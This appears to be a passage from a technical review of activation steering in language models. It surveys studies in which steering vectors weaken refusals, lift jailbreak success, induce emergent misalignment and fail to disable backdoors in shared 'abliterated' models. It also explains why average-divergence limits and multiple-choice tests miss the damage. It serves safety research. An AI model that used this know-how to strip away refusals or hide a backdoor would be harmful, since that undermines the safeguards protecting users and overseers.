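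The approach also worked in two dimensions. The prompt was a random walk over words arranged in a 5 × 5 grid, and the model learned the layout from the walk. Steering along one axis of the fitted surface moved the predictions across the grid while the other coordinate stayed nearly fixed. In a small video model of a car in a valley, steering along the curve moved the car smoothly uphill, while steering in a straight line produced blurred frames and then a sudden jump.

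The non-surjectivity theorem also applies to a fitted curve, since most of the curve's points are almost certainly not activations of any prompt either. Fitting a curve reduces the distance to natural activations, which the theorem doesn't address, but it doesn't bound that distance or test for side effects on other behaviours. It helps only at intermediate settings. The two methods agree at the end point, so someone who wants the model to answer "Thursday" can go straight there.

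Days, letters and positions on a grid have a known layout, so an experimenter knows which activations to average and in what order to connect them. Refusal and honesty have no agreed layout. To steer them along a curve, an experimenter would first have to find a layout and then show that it holds for prompts not used to fit it.

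## Side effects found in steered models

### Social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, Anthropic tested whether steering could reduce social bias in its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. Its researchers had recently used a sparse autoencoder to find features in the model. When they amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model brought the bridge into its answers, so it seemed plausible that features linked to bias could be used to control bias.

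Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured how steering with 29 features related to social bias affected a model's general ability and its scores for several kinds of bias. Steering strengths from about −5 to 5 on the paper's scale changed the bias scores with little loss of ability. Outside that range, ability declined, sometimes until the model was unusable. Steering also affected biases other than the target. For example, a feature for awareness of gender bias changed the scores for age bias.

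*Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering* (Durmus, 2024) gives examples of a model's answers at different steering strengths. The control was the same model without steering. When prompted to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and", the control produced several endings, some with "she" and one with "he".

Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, which doesn't show what later layers do when someone artificially increases the feature's activation. The usable range puts no limit on changes in other biases, because it was based on tests of general ability.

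*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a similar trade-off for a safety feature. Steering Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, towards refusal made it refuse more harmless requests and lowered its benchmark scores.

### Refusals weaken even under random vectors

Training teaches chat models to refuse harmful requests. The usual measure of how well this works is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers.

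Korznikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, found that steering can make models comply with harmful requests more often, even when nobody designed the vector to do so. This happened with both random directions and features from sparse autoencoders. A random direction doesn't represent compliance, so some of the effect must come simply from disturbing the activations. One possible reason is that models refuse only certain kinds of prompts, and a disturbed model falls back on its more general tendency to answer.

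Vu and Nguyen found that rotation in a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of six models. This seems to conflict with the result above, but a test of only a few random directions can easily miss a rare failure. If one random vector in twenty broke a given refusal, an experimenter who tried a single vector would see no effect 95% of the time.

### Vectors made for harmless purposes

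In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied vectors that a company might use to improve its product. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it in two ways.

Xiong and colleagues built the first vector to reduce refusals of harmless requests. They paired each of 100 harmless instructions with the beginning of a refusal and the beginning of a helpful answer, then found the direction that separates the two in the activations. They built the second vector to make models answer in JSON, using 400 examples to compare activations on requests with and without an instruction to use JSON.

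Both vectors did their job, according to tests on 100 new prompts each:

| Model | Valid JSON | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-it | 69% → 81% | 18% → 1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 63% → 69% | 2% → 0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 61% → 74% | 9% → 6% |

Some of these gains are small. Llama-3's refusals fell by only two prompts in 100, so there was almost nothing for the first vector to correct in that model.

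Xiong and colleagues then gave the steered and unsteered models 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. Averaged over the three models, both vectors raised the attack success rate. The increase was larger when automated attacks reworded the requests in response to the model's answers. These attacks had access only to the model's text and no control over the steering. With steering, their success rate exceeded 80% and in some cases came close to 99%.

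The result for the first vector is less surprising than the framing suggests. Xiong and colleagues made the vector by reversing the sign of a refusal vector and applied it to every prompt, so we would expect it to reduce refusals of harmful requests as well as harmless ones. Conditional steering is meant to avoid this by applying a vector only to certain prompts.

The JSON vector is the more interesting case, because file formats have no obvious connection with safety. It was also a bounded edit. If $u$ is the JSON direction, scaled to length 1, and $\bar z$ is the average component along $u$ on prompts that ask for JSON, the edit is

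$$h' = h + (\bar z - h \cdot u)\,u$$

With $u = (0, 0, 1)$ and $\bar z = 2$, the activations $(3, 4, 0)$ and $(3, 4, 5)$ both become $(3, 4, 2)$. This is clamping with equal lower and upper limits. Every edited activation therefore has a component along $u$ that is typical of real prompts, but the models still became easier to attack.

### Where the safety margin goes

Xiong and colleagues trace the effect to the first few tokens of the answer. Steering moved the activations for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones, and the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered predictions peaked sharply at the start of the answer. Openings that lead to a refusal became less likely. Because each new token depends on the earlier ones, a model that has begun an answer in a helpful tone tends to continue that way.

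A change concentrated in a few tokens can escape a limit on the average divergence. Suppose the unsteered model opens with a refusal 98% of the time, and the steered model does so 60% of the time. The divergence at that one token is

$$0.98 \ln \frac{0.98}{0.60} + 0.02 \ln \frac{0.02}{0.40} \approx 0.42$$

If the other tokens barely change, the average over a 500-token answer is about 0.0008. That is within a limit of 0.001 on the average, even though steering has made a non-refusing start 20 times as likely. The change would exceed a limit applied to each token separately.

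Repeated attempts magnify a small loss of safety. Suppose steering raises each reworded request's chance of success from 1% to 4%. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 50 of them has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, up from 39% without steering. A test that sends each harmful request only once would show a rise of three percentage points.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* audited six models from three families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, harmful requests succeeded 4% of the time without steering and 42% with a vector for self-awareness. Adding simple attacks to the steering raised the rate to 80%.

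The paper looks for the cause by comparing the vectors' directions with the refusal direction. A vector that points partly away from refusal would weaken it as a by-product. This explanation is plausible for individual vectors, and it is how the compliance vector worked. It is a poor general rule, though, since Ong and colleagues found that a vector's cosine with the refusal direction did not predict its effect on refusal. It also can't easily account for random vectors, which are nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction. The failure probably has several causes. A vector can oppose refusal directly, later layers can turn a change in some other direction into a change in refusal, or a large push can disturb the computation that recognises a harmful request.

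An intervention can also make a model safer. Activation capping reduced harmful answers by more than half in tests by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, who designed it for that purpose and tuned it on attacks. The vectors in these audits had other purposes, and nobody had tuned them to keep refusals intact.

### A vector from narrow data with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked whether a steering vector can have the same effect without changing the model's weights.

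In earlier work, Korznikov and colleagues saw little spread from one area to another with their vectors. But Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) optimised a vector to make a model write vulnerable code and found that it also made the model give harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions.

Cao and colleagues built their vector in an unusual way, from two versions of one model:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on programming requests paired with insecure code.
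2. Give the original and the fine-tuned copy the same 6,000 programming requests, without any answers, and record both sets of activations.
3. Subtract the original's activations from the copy's, average over the tokens in each request, then average over the requests.
4. Add the result, multiplied by 3, to the original model's activations while it reads the prompt and writes the first few tokens of its answer.

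The subtraction removes what the two versions share and leaves the average change that fine-tuning made. The calculation doesn't depend on this change being harmful, so the test is whether the change has harmful effects elsewhere.

The main experiments used Qwen3.5-27B and two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI, which together cover 16 categories such as disinformation and economic harm. An answer counted as misaligned if another language model judged it harmful and reasonably coherent. The unsteered model gave almost no misaligned answers, but with the vector it gave them in all 16 categories. Vectors from three other narrow types of training data (bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports) also raised the rate of misaligned answers on both test sets.

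On both sets, the steered model also had a higher overall rate than the fine-tuned copy that the vector came from. The comparison varies by category, and Cao and colleagues list eight of the 16 categories as ones where steering was worse. The steered model's harmful answers also contained less irrelevant code than the copy's, so they fitted the questions better and might be harder to recognise as the product of a faulty model.

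Part of the difference between steering and fine-tuning may come from how far each moves the activations. If fine-tuning moves the average activation at some layer from $(3, 4, 0)$ to $(3, 4, 1)$, the steering vector is the difference, $(0, 0, 1)$. Adding it three times gives $(3, 4, 3)$, which is three times as far from the original as the fine-tuned activation. A fair test of whether steering is more dangerous than fine-tuning would compare the two at equal distance, or at equal effect on the narrow task.

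StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI consist of harmful requests, so a model can do badly on them simply by refusing less. Emergent misalignment in the original sense includes harmful answers to innocent questions, which these tests don't cover. Random vectors can also weaken refusals, so steering with random vectors of the same length would be a stricter comparison than the unsteered model. Dunefsky and Cohan's result is closer to the original sense because their questions were open-ended.

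### How strength and layer changed the effect

The misalignment rate rose with steering strength at first, then fell as the output became incoherent. Cao and colleagues' definition doesn't count incoherent answers as misaligned, so the fall doesn't mean that strong steering is safer.

Testing only at the maximum strength could therefore miss the most dangerous setting, as with Hewitt's vector for four tasks. Hewitt trained that vector to behave differently at different strengths, whereas Cao and colleagues derived theirs from an average.

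Cao and colleagues found misalignment in several model families, but its severity varied a lot with the size of the model and the layer. Middle-to-late layers gave the strongest and most consistent effect, and vectors from later in fine-tuning captured more of it. A vector that seems safe at one layer may therefore be unsafe at another, and testing a smaller model from the same family is a poor substitute for testing the model that will be used.

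### Backdoors that steering failed to switch off

In the cases so far, steering worked but also had unwanted effects. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) describes an attempt in which steering mostly failed to produce the intended effect and did damage that was easy to miss.

A backdoored model behaves normally until its prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does something its user doesn't want. Harabor and colleagues worried about models that volunteers modify and share. More than 9,000 models on the website Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning someone has removed their refusal direction. Each model's weights differ from the original's, so someone could hide a backdoor among the changes.

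Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used a direction from Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, a post about detecting backdoored behaviour from a model's activations. A user can compute this direction from six questions in the post without knowing the trigger.

Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones. No single intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor normally doesn't know its trigger.

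A direction that detects a behaviour well can be useless for controlling it. A probe can use any part of the activation that differs when the backdoor is active, but steering works only if it changes a part that later layers use to produce the behaviour. In the two-number example of patching through an unused pathway, the first number identified the landmark perfectly, but changing it did nothing. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that calls this the "predict/control discrepancy".

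Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. A multiple-choice test usually compares the model's scores for a few letters at a single token, whereas a written answer is a long chain of tokens, each of which depends on the ones before. Suppose steering gives every token a 1% chance of ruining the answer. The model's multiple-choice score would fall by about one point, but only 13% of its 200-token answers would be intact.

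### SteerScope: 23 methods on the same tests

These studies used different models, vectors and tests, so we can't tell from their numbers which method has the fewest side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods under the same conditions. Its evaluation suite, SteerScope, has 15 measures: one for the intended effect, eleven for side effects, one for performance in other languages, and two for how much a method depends on its training examples.

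The task was to work a given concept into answers to ordinary instructions. For each of 500 concepts, a language model wrote 72 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair containing the concept and the other not. Most methods used these pairs to build or train their interventions. GPT-4o-mini then rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the concept, how fluent it was, and how relevant it was to the instruction. The steered models were the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and methods that act at a single layer used layer 20.

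For the main baseline, Yang and colleagues had another language model write a short instruction to include the concept, which they placed before the user's question. For a second control, called Random, they built a steering vector in the usual way after shuffling the labels on the examples, so that the vector no longer represented the concept.

To combine the side effects, Yang and colleagues computed

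$$D = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} d_j$$

where $d_j$ is the loss on measure $j$ compared with the unsteered model, as a fraction of that measure's range. Improvements count as negative losses. The eleven measures cover relevance, fluency, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, following precise instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones.

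No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt while keeping $D$ as low. The strongest competitor was A-PSR, which acts at every layer and adjusts its strength to each token's activation. It raised concept expression by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, with $D$ at 0.11 and 0.12.

The table shows some of the results, scored from 0 to 2, on English prompts for 50 of the concepts. "Mean difference" is the usual steering vector.

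| Method | 2B: concept gain | 2B: relevance loss | 2B: fluency loss | 9B: concept gain | 9B: relevance loss | 9B: fluency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Spherical Steering | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| ODESteer | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
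| Random | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

A-PSR makes the model express the concept more strongly than the prompt does, but the prompt does better on some other measures. The prompt is better than the mean difference in every column.

Bhalla and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion two years earlier with four smaller or older models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 8B. They used 210 open-ended prompts, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?", whose answers could include almost any topic. Even in this easy setting, they found that interventions often made the text less coherent and did worse than simple prompting.

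### Does preserving length help?

Like Slerp, Spherical Steering rotates each activation towards the steering direction without changing its length. If changes in length were the main cause of damage, this method should reduce fluency less than plain addition does for the same gain.

In Yang and colleagues' tests on the 2-billion-parameter model, Spherical Steering lost almost three times as much fluency as it gained in concept expression. The mean-difference method lost slightly less than it gained. In the larger model, Spherical Steering expressed the concept no more strongly than the random control.

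Yang and colleagues tried a range of strengths for each method and kept the one with the best overall score, the harmonic mean of the ratings for concept, relevance and fluency. This mean is zero if any rating is zero, so a method scores poorly if it expresses the concept by ruining the text. Spherical Steering's average overall score was no higher at other strengths, so raising the strength would not have helped.

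The result fits Aparin and Gaintseva's finding that strong rotation harms fluency more than addition does. But it is weaker evidence about length, because Spherical Steering and the mean difference also turn the activations by different amounts. Spherical Steering has two further internal settings, and Yang and colleagues used the same values for both models, so better tuning might have improved its results.

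ODESteer also had little effect on this task, which shows that a careful geometric design doesn't guarantee a useful result. This doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues' better results, which were on different tasks (truthfulness and toxicity). In general, the methods that trained their intervention on the desired output had better trade-offs than those that computed a direction from activation statistics. Training penalises a direction that fails to produce the right text, while averaging activations doesn't test what text the direction produces.

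### What the composite score can hide

A single number for eleven side effects does not show how they are distributed. A $D$ of 0.12 could mean a loss of 12 points out of 100 on every measure, or a loss of all 100 points on one measure and about three points on each of the other ten.

Because the losses are signed, harms and improvements can cancel, which is a particular problem for safety. Suppose a vector makes a model more compliant overall, so that it answers harmful requests 30 percentage points more often and refuses harmless ones 30 percentage points less often. The first change adds 0.3 to the sum and the second subtracts 0.3, so $D$ stays the same. The failure that Xiong and colleagues found could therefore leave the composite score unchanged. Siu and colleagues' entanglement score squares each change, so it would include both.

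Five of the eleven measures also rely on the model's scores for a set of candidate answers, a kind of test that Harabor and colleagues found can miss damage to the text a model writes. The measures of fluency, relevance, mathematics and instruction following partly make up for this because they use written answers.

Yang and colleagues checked whether the result depended on weighting the side effects equally. They drew a million random sets of weights and counted how often some competing method, at some strength, had both a stronger effect and a smaller weighted side effect than the prompt. With all sets of weights equally likely, this happened in less than 0.2% of draws for either model. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, it happened in 11% of draws for the smaller model and 8% for the larger. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects may find a method that beats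 the prompt on those.

The ratings are noisy. The rating prompts for GPT-4o-mini come from an earlier benchmark, AxBench, for which five people each scored 30 steered answers. GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 between one person and another. Averaging over hundreds of concepts removes much of this noise, but not any bias that GPT-4o-mini and the people share.

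### More damage in other languages

Yang and colleagues repeated the test with instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, and compared each result with the unsteered model's result in the same language. The concept usually appeared about as strongly as in English, but the damage was often greater.

Steering the 2-billion-parameter model with the mean difference increased concept expression by 0.31 in English and by an average of 0.31 in the other languages. But the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the other languages, and the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58. With the prompt, the loss of relevance rose from 0.11 to 0.20, and fluency hardly changed.

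In that model, 13 methods, including the prompts and fine-tuning, had a clear overall effect in English. Relevance suffered more in the other languages than in English for 11 of them, and fluency did for nine. In the 9-billion-parameter model, relevance suffered more in the other languages for 14 of 15 methods, and fluency did for ten. A strength that seems acceptable when tested in English can therefore be too high for other languages, and checking that the concept still appears would not reveal the problem.

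In the smaller model, the prompt kept essentially all of its overall benefit, and every activation method kept less. Results were more mixed in the larger model, where A-PSR kept 96% and the prompt 95%, and two methods with small effects in English did slightly better in the other languages.

### The case for steering despite these results

Weak steering sometimes had beneficial side effects that nobody had predicted. In the smaller model, some vectors at low strength raised accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU. Yang and colleagues reversed the vectors to see whether any small disturbance would help, and the gains disappeared or became losses. The improvement therefore depended on the vectors' direction, which suggests that the concepts they represent overlap with something useful for the test.

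A-PSR also has the advantage of adjustable strength. A user could trade some fluency for a stronger effect, or the reverse, while the prompt in this comparison had only one setting. A user who needs the concept to appear as strongly as possible might reasonably accept the extra side effects. However, a second, simpler prompt, which told the model to include the concept whether or not it made sense, scored 1.45 in the larger model, slightly above A-PSR's 1.41. That prompt lowered relevance by 0.51, compared with 0.20 for A-PSR.

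The ranking also depends on how much training data is available. With all 144 labelled answers per concept, A-PSR had a higher overall score than the prompt in both models. When Yang and colleagues trained it on only 24 answers per concept, its average gain was 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.91 in the larger. On the same questions, the prompt, which needs no labelled answers, gained 0.79 and 1.06. The ordinary mean-difference vector kept a relatively large share of its effect with few examples, though that effect was small to begin with.

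Results from two small models released in 2024 are limited evidence about models in general. Layer 20 is about 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% of the way through the larger, so differences between their results could reflect depth as well as size. Methods that act at one layer might also do better at a different layer. The task may favour prompts, because it is easy to ask a model to mention a topic. Prompts may work less well for making a model more truthful or helping it resist a user's attempts to change its behaviour.

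Prompting and steering can also be combined. Panickssery and colleagues found that adding a vector to a model that already had a suitable prompt increased the effect further. SteerScope compares the two only as alternatives, so it does not show whether adding a weak vector to a good prompt would be worth the side effects.
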